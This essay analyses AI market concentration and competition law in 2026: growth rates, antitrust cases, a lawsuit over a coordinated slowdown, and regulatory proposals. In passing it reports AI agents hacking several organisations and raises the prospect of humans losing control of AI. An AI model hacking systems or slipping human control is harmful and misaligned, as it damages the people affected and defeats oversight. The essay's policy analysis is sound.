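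Suppose a company's rivals and the governments that might oppose it are together 50 times as powerful as it is. If their power stays the same and the company's doubles every year, they have about five and a half years to form a coalition before it matches them. If the company's power doubles every four months, they have a little under two years. A coalition that takes three years to form would succeed only in the first case.

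The historical examples in the essay are mostly conquerors who failed. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, but when they slowed down, their enemies had time to combine. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which were hostile to each other, fought together against Germany. The essay argues that AI could make a company grow too fast for its rivals to combine against it, because agents can replace workers and a developer can create more of them within hours.

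Its main evidence is that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, or about 39 per cent a month. In the third quarter, revenue grew 13 to 14 per cent a month. Even that slower pace, if it continued, would take Anthropic past $1 trillion of annual revenue in less than two years. But Goldman Sachs's forecast of $636 billion for 2030 implies that growth will slow sharply.

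Revenue is also a poor measure of power over opponents, because a government has courts, police and the ability to tax even without joining a coalition. The American order that took Fable offline in June, for example, did not require one.

The essay instead describes Anthropic's disputes with the American government as an early attempt to restrain the company, and attributes Anthropic's success largely to its technology being indispensable. There is some support for this outside the United States. Kahn relays a report that the British government has been assessing how much its economy would suffer without access to the leading American models. Dependence makes a government slower to cut off a supplier, but it also gives the government a strong reason to pay for alternatives, which are available today.

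Rivals have responded too. The essay interprets Meta's price cuts and the open letter on open-weight models that Anthropic did not sign as the start of a coalition. Both have simpler explanations, since a company that is behind often cuts prices and Nvidia sells more chips if more companies can run models.

Even a fast transition might not make a private company dominant. If OpenAI stays level with Anthropic, the most likely dominant power is a group within the American government together with a few key developers, according to the essay author's reply to readers. One reader doubted that people would be in control at all. Losing human control would be far more serious than a monopoly, and competition between developers wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

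The developers could also give everyone more time by slowing down. Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown after AI agents hacked several organisations in 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company is ahead.

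### The case for slower change and smaller profits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

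If they are right, the escape-velocity argument fails because customers adopt AI too slowly. A hospital that needs five years to change how it treats patients won't buy ten times as much AI just because a model has become ten times better. The developer's income from the hospital, and its influence over it, will grow only as fast as the hospital changes how it works.

A developer could start its own AI-run companies so that it depends less on existing organisations changing how they work. These companies would still need licences, equipment and customers willing to trust them. Software would be the easiest industry to start in, and hospitals would be among the hardest.

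Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Anthropic's test results partly support this. Claude did extremely well at making code faster, which can be scored with a timer, and much worse at improving on a good researcher's choice of direction. Yet Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude did the scoring, and programming is easier to check than running a hospital. But if the gap is closing this fast in programming, it might also close in other fields.

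The economist Noah Smith questions whether AI will earn large profits at all. Even when a technology is extremely useful, competition can pass most of the benefit to customers. Douglas, replying to Baker, similarly predicted that if all went well, competition between developers would bring the cost of everything down towards the cost of energy. That would make customers much richer, but not necessarily the developers.

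Recent price cuts fit this view. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Small profits would also weaken the research loop, because the leader would have less money to outspend its followers on chips. But Smith's argument holds only if competition lasts. If one developer pulled far ahead, the low prices of 2026 would be a poor guide to what it could charge in 2030.

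### Observations that would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about things that people can measure over the next few years.

| What to measure | If one company is pulling away | If competition is holding | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | The leader speeds up much more than its rivals | All the main developers speed up | 1.9 times the old pace at Anthropic; METR's report covers no rivals |
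| Gap between the best models | Rivals fail at a growing share of the leader's tasks | Rivals soon match each new ability | The lead changes hands often |
| Access to the best model | The developer keeps it for its own businesses | Customers get it within months | Fable is public; some newer models are internal |
| Price of the best model | It rises without higher costs | It falls as rivals catch up | Falling |
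| Developer's revenue growth | It speeds up as the company gets larger | It slows down | Anthropic's slowed in the third quarter |
| Work outside software | The developer runs other businesses at lower cost than their owners | The owners do as well with rented models | Developers mostly sell models, tools and engineers' time |

Research speed is the most useful of these because it should change before prices or revenue do. METR's method would work at other developers if they agreed to it. If Anthropic were improving at four times its old pace while OpenAI and Google stayed at twice theirs, that would be the strongest evidence yet that one company was pulling ahead. If all three were at four times, AI would be changing much faster than most institutions could handle, but no company would be pulling ahead.

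Internal models need the same scrutiny, because a developer that was getting far ahead of its rivals would have good reasons to hide it. An obvious lead would alarm governments and competitors, so the developer could keep its public models only slightly ahead while its internal ones improved much faster. Outsiders could detect this only by testing models before release or by noticing that the developer was using a growing share of its computing power internally.

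## What competition law can and cannot reach

A developer could pull far ahead of its rivals without breaking American law, which doesn't prohibit monopoly itself. Anyone who sues a developer for monopolisation under the Sherman Act of 1890 must define a market, show that the developer has monopoly power in it, and identify conduct that excluded rivals by some means other than a better or cheaper product. European law applies at a lower level of market power and places more duties on dominant companies.

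### Defining the market

Competition agencies usually imagine that one company owned every product in a proposed market, and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent. If too many customers would leave, the market must also include whatever they would buy instead. The share of sales the company can afford to lose is:

break-even loss = x / (x + m)

Here x is the price rise and m is the margin on each sale, both as percentages of the old price. Anthropic's margin was about 66 per cent in the first half of 2026, so a 5 per cent price rise would break even if it lost 5/71, or about 7 per cent, of sales. If more than 7 per cent of sales would move from closed models to open-weight ones, open models belong in the same market. That much switching seems likely for summarising emails and much less likely for a programming task that takes a day, so a plaintiff would probably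 try to define a market limited to the hardest work.

Customers' willingness to switch products can be a misleading test of competition when prices are already high. In 1956 the Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials, partly because customers readily switched between them. Critics replied that a monopolist raises its price until customers start to switch, so switching at that price doesn't show that the market was competitive.

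### Showing monopoly power

A case against a developer would probably fail at this step today, at least in the business market. American courts look for lasting market power and typically a share of more than half of sales. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell by about half in less than a year. Half of the businesses that pay for AI on Ramp pay both Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI is more exposed in the consumer market, where ChatGPT has between 56 and 81 per cent of use, depending on the measure. But most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI could make the service worse without losing them. A plaintiff could instead allege attempted monopolisation, which requires intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. That claim can succeed with a smaller market share, though easy entry by competitors would still count against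 it.

### When a developer cuts off an application company

If a developer had a lasting monopoly in models for difficult legal work and stopped supplying a lease-review company on the day it launched its own lease-review product, two Supreme Court cases would shape the outcome.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. For years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company then demanded worse terms for its rival, ended the joint ticket, and refused to sell the rival its own lift tickets even at the full retail price. The rival's share of Aspen's skiers fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company.

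In *Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected an antitrust claim against Verizon, a telephone company that had been slow to connect its competitors' customers to its network. A telecommunications statute had forced Verizon to share the network, so Verizon had not abandoned a voluntary and profitable arrangement. The Court also warned that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms on which rivals must deal, and it described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

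The federal appeals court for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, set out three conditions for the *Aspen* exception in a 2020 case about the chip designer Qualcomm.

| Condition | *Aspen* | *Trinko* | The lease-review company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its only conceivable reason was to give up profit now and gain more by excluding a rival | The jury found no good reason | Not shown | Hard to prove |
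| It still sells the product to similar customers | Yes, to skiers | No | Yes, through the API |

The earlier lease-review example shows why the second condition is difficult. When the application companies' software was better, the developer earned $2,025 by supplying them and $1,600 by replacing them. Giving up $425 would look like a sacrifice that made sense only if the developer expected to raise prices later. But if its own software was just as good, it would lose nothing by replacing them. The developer could also say that it was short of computing power or worried about misuse.

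Quietly giving rivals worse service would be even harder to challenge than cutting them off completely, because it resembles the delays in *Trinko*. A low price for the developer's own product is also hard to challenge, because in *linkLine* (2009) the Supreme Court rejected margin-squeeze claims against a company with no duty to supply its rivals. A coding company that paid $500 for the tokens included in the developer's own $200 subscription would therefore have to prove that the developer priced the subscription below cost and could later recover its losses.

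American law is stricter when a monopolist attaches conditions to supply. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. A dominant developer would be in a similar position if it supplied only application companies that promised not to use rival models.

### Android Auto and the European duty to supply

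European Union law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The EU's courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent and sometimes find it at around 40 per cent. They also recognise a margin squeeze as a separate abuse, so if its supplier were dominant, the coding company would have a better claim under EU law than under US law.

EU law used to treat most refusals to supply nearly as cautiously as American law does. In a 1998 case about the home delivery of newspapers in Austria, the Court of Justice required a competitor to show that the service was indispensable. The Court relaxed that requirement for some digital platforms in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Italian competition authority had fined Google €102 million for refusing to make an Italian app for finding and booking electric car chargers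 work with Android Auto.

The Court ruled that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could succeed without the platform, as long as the owner built the platform for other companies' use as well as its own. The owner can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. If the necessary software doesn't exist yet, the owner must build it within a reasonable time and may charge a fair price.

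This judgment fits an assistant that other companies connect their services to, such as ChatGPT, better than it fits the sale of a model. If OpenAI were dominant and kept a travel company's app out of ChatGPT to favour its own, the travel company would not have to prove that it needed ChatGPT to survive. An application company that buys access to Claude through the API could argue that Anthropic built the API for outsiders too, but no EU court has decided whether a model counts as a platform in this sense. The company would also have to show that Anthropic was dominant.

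### Which AI services the platform rules cover

The EU and Britain also have rules that apply to large platforms before anyone proves an abuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The Act covers ten categories of service, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. A chatbot might count as a virtual assistant or a search engine, but a model sold through an API fits neither description well.

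The Act still affects AI through services that the Commission has already designated. The clearest example is the July order requiring Google to share search data with AI rivals and open Android to them.

In Britain, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for how the company conducts it. The company must have global revenue above £25 billion or British revenue above £1 billion. Anthropic probably meets the first test, since Goldman Sachs forecasts revenue of $53 billion for 2026. But the CMA must also find substantial and entrenched market power, looking at least five years ahead. That would be difficult to show for Anthropic while the leading model changes every few months.

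Google has strategic market status in search, and both Google and Apple have it in mobile platforms. The search designation of October 2025 covered Google's AI Overviews but not its Gemini assistant. On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed adding Microsoft's business software, which about 20 million people in Britain use each month. The CMA's areas for investigation include whether other AI suppliers can compete on equal terms with Microsoft's Copilot. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) expects a final decision by 13 February 2027. Microsoft says customers can already use its products alongside competing ones, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*.

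All these rules concern companies that control a route to customers, so they would do little about a developer whose only advantage was a better model.

### WhatsApp, Google Search and Microsoft

The WhatsApp case shows how quickly the EU can act when a platform owner shuts out rival chatbots. In January 2026, Meta banned rival chatbots from WhatsApp, leaving only its own assistant. OpenAI had reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT there (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). Italy and Brazil first obtained exemptions for their users. Meta then offered rivals access for a fee, which the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said was too high for them to sustain.

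On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots while it investigates. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest, and that disobeying it could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that companies as large as OpenAI would use a paid product for free. The Commission published its full reasoning in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* says the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that chatbots don't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

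According to the Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026), the Commission used ordinary competition law for the order, not the Digital Markets Act.

In the United States, the most important antitrust remedies affecting AI come from a case about search. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The remedies, which took effect in February 2026, require Google to share some search data with competitors and forbid exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. Google can still pay Apple and others to include these products on their devices.

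AI companies had received nothing under the Google search ruling by late May. *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that a technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the rules on who qualifies. Google wants the appeals court to exclude companies such as OpenAI, whose products didn't exist in the period the case covers. *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the states have asked the same court to consider banning payments for default placement. The court will hear the appeal in January 2027.

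The FTC has been investigating Microsoft since November 2024. It has demanded information from at least six competitors about Microsoft's licensing terms and its bundling of AI tools with Windows and Office. News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* reports that about a third of the questions in an early demand to Microsoft concerned AI, and that the agency wanted to know whether the investment in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop competing projects. The FTC has not accused Microsoft of breaking the law. In a separate case, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who objected to Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports.

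FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doesn't seem inclined to pursue model developers. In August 2026 he called competition between them "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models arriving almost weekly. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he saw more danger in chips, energy and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze AI developers. Frequent releases are reasonable evidence of rivalry, but they don't show whether customers with the hardest tasks have a real choice.

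### Mergers, hiring deals and minority stakes

Merger law can stop a deal before harm occurs, so it avoids many of the problems with monopolisation cases. But the usual concentration test misses vertical deals. If a developer with 30 per cent of the model market bought a company with 40 per cent of the legal software market, the HHI would not change in either market, because neither company sells in the other's. The agencies would instead have to show that the merged company could deny its models to competing legal applications and would gain from doing so.

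Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could tie developers on the platform to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. The European Commission would not normally review the deal, because a review usually requires at least two of the merging companies to each have more than €250 million in EU revenue, and Hugging Face has only about $150 million worldwide. National authorities can sometimes refer smaller deals to the Commission. Nvidia has challenged such a referral over its purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule on 16 December.

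Companies can also get most of what they want from a start-up without buying it. After OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Companies may not have to notify the US government of such deals in advance, though the agencies can still challenge them. In 2024 the UK's CMA decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had taken on the team and its know-how, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

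Minority stakes are harder for competition law to reach. American merger law covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of Anthropic but have few votes. The CMA examined Google's stake in 2024 and concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's policy. A test based on control can miss how ownership itself weakens the incentive to compete.

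### The lawsuit over slowing down

A single developer may slow its research whenever it likes, but an agreement between competitors to slow down can violate competition law without proof that any of them has a monopoly.

Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four developers in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that customers will get less for their money if the leading developers agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

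Plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement. Courts don't infer one merely because competitors act alike or share an opinion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but he didn't set a limit on the speed of development or make OpenAI's conduct depend on anyone else's.

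The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several developers, that described intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure gives the companies a motive for an agreement, but the signatories were asking governments to act, and American law generally protects joint lobbying. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Any private promises made in those talks would be much stronger evidence than the public posts. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have released better models since September.

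If the developers did agree to delay their models, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding between engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

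Agreements that limit technology can break the law even when prices don't change. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The case is only partly comparable to an agreement to slow AI development, because the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been, while an AI slowdown is supposed to make products safer.

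### Should safety have an exemption?

The safety case for cooperation is that even a well-meaning developer can lose money by being careful alone. Suppose two developers can each release a new model now or spend three months making it safe. If both release now or both wait, each earns $5 billion. If only one waits, it earns $2 billion and the other earns $8 billion. Each therefore earns $3 billion more by releasing now, whatever the other does. If each early release has a one in ten chance of causing $20 billion of damage to the public, the expected loss from two releases is $4 billion. An agreement to wait would avoid that loss without reducing either developer's earnings, though customers would get the models later.

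Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of competition, said that no frontier developer had asked for a meeting (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

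Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", though he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The article also quotes Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver.

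The earlier free-entry model shows how safety tests could keep competitors out. A market of size 1,600 with training costs of 16 per developer supports nine developers. If the leaders agreed on safety tests that added 9 to every developer's fixed costs, the market would support only seven. The tests might justify the loss of two developers, but the companies that remained would have chosen the tests.

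A slowdown could also save the leaders money. Halving Anthropic's computing for research, training and internal use would save it about $6 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, and an agreement would remove much of the risk that a rival would overtake it in the meantime. The companies would therefore have a reason to prolong a slowdown after the danger had passed, though this doesn't show that Amodei's concern is insincere.

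Most proposals for cooperation don't go nearly that far, and the legal risk depends on what the developers share or agree:

| Cooperation | Benefit for safety | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about attacks and flaws | Faster repairs | Low |
| Testing each other's models | Finds problems the developer missed | Moderate, if testers learn rivals' plans |
| Setting a common safety standard | Stops companies from cutting corners | Moderate to high, if newcomers can't meet it |
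| Refusing customers suspected of distillation | May keep dangerous abilities from spreading | High, if it also blocks honest rivals |
| Agreeing when to train or release models | More time to prepare | Very high |

The American agencies said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this guidance is a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities but doesn't settle whether competitors may discuss release dates or the pace of development. Woodward has said the administration may update the guidance.

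Reported cooperation against distillation is harder to classify. In April the Justice Department's acting competition chief, Omeed Assefi, said his staff were monitoring the area after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copied their models (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Sharing technical signs of an attack is like sharing information about cyber threats, but a joint blacklist of customers would be closer to a boycott.

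The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so their answers are modest evidence of what the profession thinks. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a case from the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of the safety code.

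Guidance would tell developers when the agencies are likely to sue, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue for triple damages. A 1984 law already limits damages to the actual loss for joint research projects that notify the government. It doesn't cover promises to restrict each member's separate research, so it could help with joint safety testing but not with a slowdown.

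Developers could do a lot of useful safety work together under existing competition law, and guidance could make them less wary of doing so. The case for an exemption is strongest if the danger requires all developers to slow down at once. Even then, a government could order a pause, which would also bind companies that had refused to join a voluntary one.

### Does Project Glasswing restrain trade?

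A security company that couldn't get Mythos might argue that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, is an illegal agreement. It would say that Anthropic gave some security companies, such as CrowdStrike, a better tool than their competitors could buy, and that the partners benefited from keeping the group small.

Each partner has a contract with Anthropic, so there are agreements. But a supplier can normally choose its customers, and a court would weigh the security benefits of these contracts against any harm to competition. The claim would be much stronger if CrowdStrike and the other partners had a say in admitting their competitors, or had asked Anthropic to keep them out. There is no public evidence of either. Anthropic has also expanded the programme and released Fable to the public, so an excluded company would have to show harm from the remaining restrictions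 on cybersecurity work.

### How long cases take

Most competition cases last far longer than a lead in AI.

| Case | Began | Latest or final stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, EU | 2010 | Final judgment, 2024 | About 14 years |
| Google search, US | October 2020 | Appeal hearing, January 2027 | Over 6 years |
| FTC against Meta, US | December 2020 | Appeal hearing, January 2027 | About 6 years |
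| Microsoft investigation, US | November 2024 | No decision | 2 years so far |
| Microsoft designation, UK | May 2026 | Decision due February 2027 | 9 months |
| WhatsApp temporary order, EU | December 2025 | Order, June 2026 | 6 months |

*DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) gives the dates of the two American appeals. Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission that found EU investigations into infringements last almost four years on average. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted AI prices has been falling by about 6 per cent a month. If that rate continued, AI of the same quality that cost $1 at the start of a four-year investigation would cost about 5 cents at the end.

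Fast change can also defeat a case completely. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising personal social networking and lost in November 2025, because the judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe a widespread worry that litigation can't keep up with technology. A more comforting interpretation is that new competitors had already curbed Meta's power, as the lawsuit was meant to do. Such competition eventually helps customers, but it doesn't help a company that failed while waiting for it.

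Temporary orders are the best remedy so far, although the WhatsApp order came almost five months after Meta's ban took effect. An American application company could ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which can be granted within weeks. But the company would have to show that it was likely to win, so it would immediately face the problems with monopoly power and *Trinko*. When OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, the contract gave Cursor about three months' notice, which is enough time to move to another model but probably not to win a case.

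## Regulation, corporate control and public alternatives

Competition cases are slow partly because a court has to establish what a company did and whom it harmed. Several proposals would instead set rules for developers in advance or give their customers alternative suppliers. These proposals would weaken different sources of market power, so one that protects a company selling applications for lawyers may not reduce the cost of training a rival model.

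| Proposal | What it would weaken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-access duties | A developer's ability to give rivals worse service or withhold models | Audits; less reward for building new products |
| Ban on competing with customers | The motive to favour the developer's own products | Loss of useful products, such as Claude Code |
| Portability | Switching costs | Agreeing on standards and updating them |
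| Public computing or public models | Barriers to entry | Public money |
| Open-weight releases | Dependence on a supplier's permission | Misuse of models that nobody can recall |
| Price regulation | High prices | Less investment in new models |

### Equal-access duties

Besanson calls the most detailed of these proposals Neutral Inference. It has four parts:

- **Equal service.** A developer may not give its own products materially better service than similar customers get through the API. It publishes its speeds, error rates and limits, and auditors check them by sending identical requests both ways.
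- **Open routing.** When an assistant chooses a tool for the user, the developer records which tools were eligible and whether any of their owners had a commercial deal with it. It may not keep choosing its own tool when another is objectively better.
- **Fair terms.** Similar customers get similar prices and conditions, and the developer may not punish those that also use other models.
- **Disclosed release tiers.** A developer that restricts its best model publishes the reason, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and states the technical conditions for a wider release.

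The duties would apply only to a developer whose customers depend on it heavily and would find switching costly, that competes with those customers in several markets, and that has demonstrably discriminated. Besanson judged in April 2026 that Google and OpenAI met all these conditions. That judgment seems premature, because the last condition requires a measured gap in service and Besanson found no systematic public measurements. A regulator would have to run the audits first.

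The audits would be difficult. A developer's own application may search the web or reuse stored answers in ways the API doesn't, so a difference in speed could just mean the application is better designed. Besanson would repeat the tests over several months, but the leading developers now replace their models faster than that. A developer could also comply without helping anyone, by slowing down its own product.

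Besanson would therefore tolerate small gaps, partly to preserve the incentive to invest. The estimate that the duties would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year deserves little weight because it depends on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user.

In a commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy supports a simpler rule from a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The rule would ban unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers and leave regulators or courts to decide what that means. If Anthropic supplied one contract-review company and refused another, it would have to give a good reason, and wanting to sell its own contract-review tool presumably wouldn't count.

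A rule this short is easier to keep up to date than a list of technical duties, but much would depend on the meaning of "similarly situated". If Cursor, which belongs to a rival model developer, is not similarly situated to Harvey, which does not, the rule would have allowed every known cut-off so far. MacCarthy thinks the United States would need a new law, and that Congress is unlikely to pass one in the current political climate.

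### A ban on competing with customers

A ban would remove the motive for discrimination. If Anthropic could sell only models, it would want every legal application to work as well as possible. But MacCarthy says a ban makes no sense, because developers' skills benefit customers in fields such as coding. Besanson considers separation a last resort. Separation could also bring back the double margin that raised the price in the lease-review example.

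The United States tried a ban of this kind on railways. In the early 1900s several railways in Pennsylvania controlled coal mines while also carrying coal for independent mines. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods that they had produced or owned. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it held. This made it easy for railways to avoid the ban by holding their mines through separate companies, and the Court was still breaking up one of these combinations of railway and mines in 1920.

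The break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984 worked better. It separated the local networks from AT&T's long-distance business and made the local companies connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent to a little over half by the mid-1990s.

But the local networks were lasting monopolies, and engineers knew exactly where one company's network ended and another's began. AI developers compete with each other, and the line between model and application moves each time a model improves and takes over some of the work that applications used to do. ChatGPT is an application, so a strict ban would force OpenAI to sell it or close it. A ban would make more sense if one developer had a lasting lead and had repeatedly broken a lighter rule.

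### Portability, public computing and open models

Portability rules would make it easier for customers to leave a developer. The rules could require common formats for requests and let customers take their instructions, records and test results with them. Besanson notes that software for routing requests between models already does some of this.

In the earlier example, a company needed almost four months to recover a switching cost of $150,000, by which time another model might be in the lead. If portability cut the cost to $50,000, the company would recover it in about five weeks. However, much of the cost comes from testing whether a new model makes different mistakes, which would still be necessary with a common format. Still, portability interferes little with developers' investment, and it would make their other methods of control less effective.

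Public computing would help newcomers with the cost of training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, set up a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The level of funding matters a great deal. By the earlier cost formula, a public laboratory with a tenth of the leading developer's budget would trail it by about 13 months. A tenth of Anthropic's spending on research computing was about $1.2 billion a year at its early 2026 rate, and that figure has probably risen since.

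A public model a year behind the frontier could be a useful fallback for courts, schools and hospitals, but it wouldn't put much pressure on prices for the hardest work. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would add much to an industry that already attracts so much private investment. A government laboratory would have to bid for the same chips and researchers, and some of its spending would displace private spending. They would support a laboratory that pursued a specific goal the market was likely to neglect.

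Governments could also fund open-weight models, or at least avoid restricting them, since application companies can keep using these models whatever their suppliers decide. The strongest objection is safety, because a developer can't withdraw a released model that turns out to help attackers. Forcing developers to publish their best models would also let rivals copy them at once, so developers would have little reason to pay for the next one.

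### Price regulation and the case for waiting

A regulator could treat a dominant developer like an electricity company and cap its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. This would directly address monopoly pricing, including by a developer that overcharged all its customers equally.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as cost. The hypothetical developer from earlier just recovers its $1 billion training cost by selling 250 million units at $6 each. But if only half of its training runs produce a model that anyone wants to buy, it has to recover $2 billion from each successful model, which takes a price of $10. If a regulator looked only at the successful model and capped the price at $6, the developer would lose an average of $500 million per training run and would stop taking the risk.

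Goldstein and Salib think price regulation would be a disaster for AI because the regulator would have to decide which improvements to pay for, when even the best researchers disagree about what will work. They favor doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

Goldstein and Salib base this on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. They describe that work as finding that companies innovate most when competition is strong enough to push them but weak enough to let them profit. A frontier developer may earn unusually high profits for a few months, until followers catch up and it has to improve its model again. If so, today's concentration could be close to ideal for innovation.

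This is a good argument against capping prices while followers are only a few months behind. It would be much weaker if the lag grew to two years, because the leader could then keep its high profits without improving much. It also has little bearing on equal-access duties, since Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis. An equal-access duty could stop a developer from slowing down Harvey's requests, for example, without preventing it from recovering the cost of training Claude.

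Waiting to regulate also has a political risk. Narechania and Sitaraman, whose case for early regulation Goldstein and Salib dispute, warn that a developer will be better able to resist regulation once it is a monopolist. Regulators could reduce that risk by collecting data on service, prices and unreleased models now, and imposing heavier duties only if the data showed a problem.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

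Safety rules could reduce competition even if that is not their purpose. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that distributing AI widely might be the best answer to its risks, and that regulation would concentrate it in a few hands. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, added that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules those groups want (The Indian Express, 2026).

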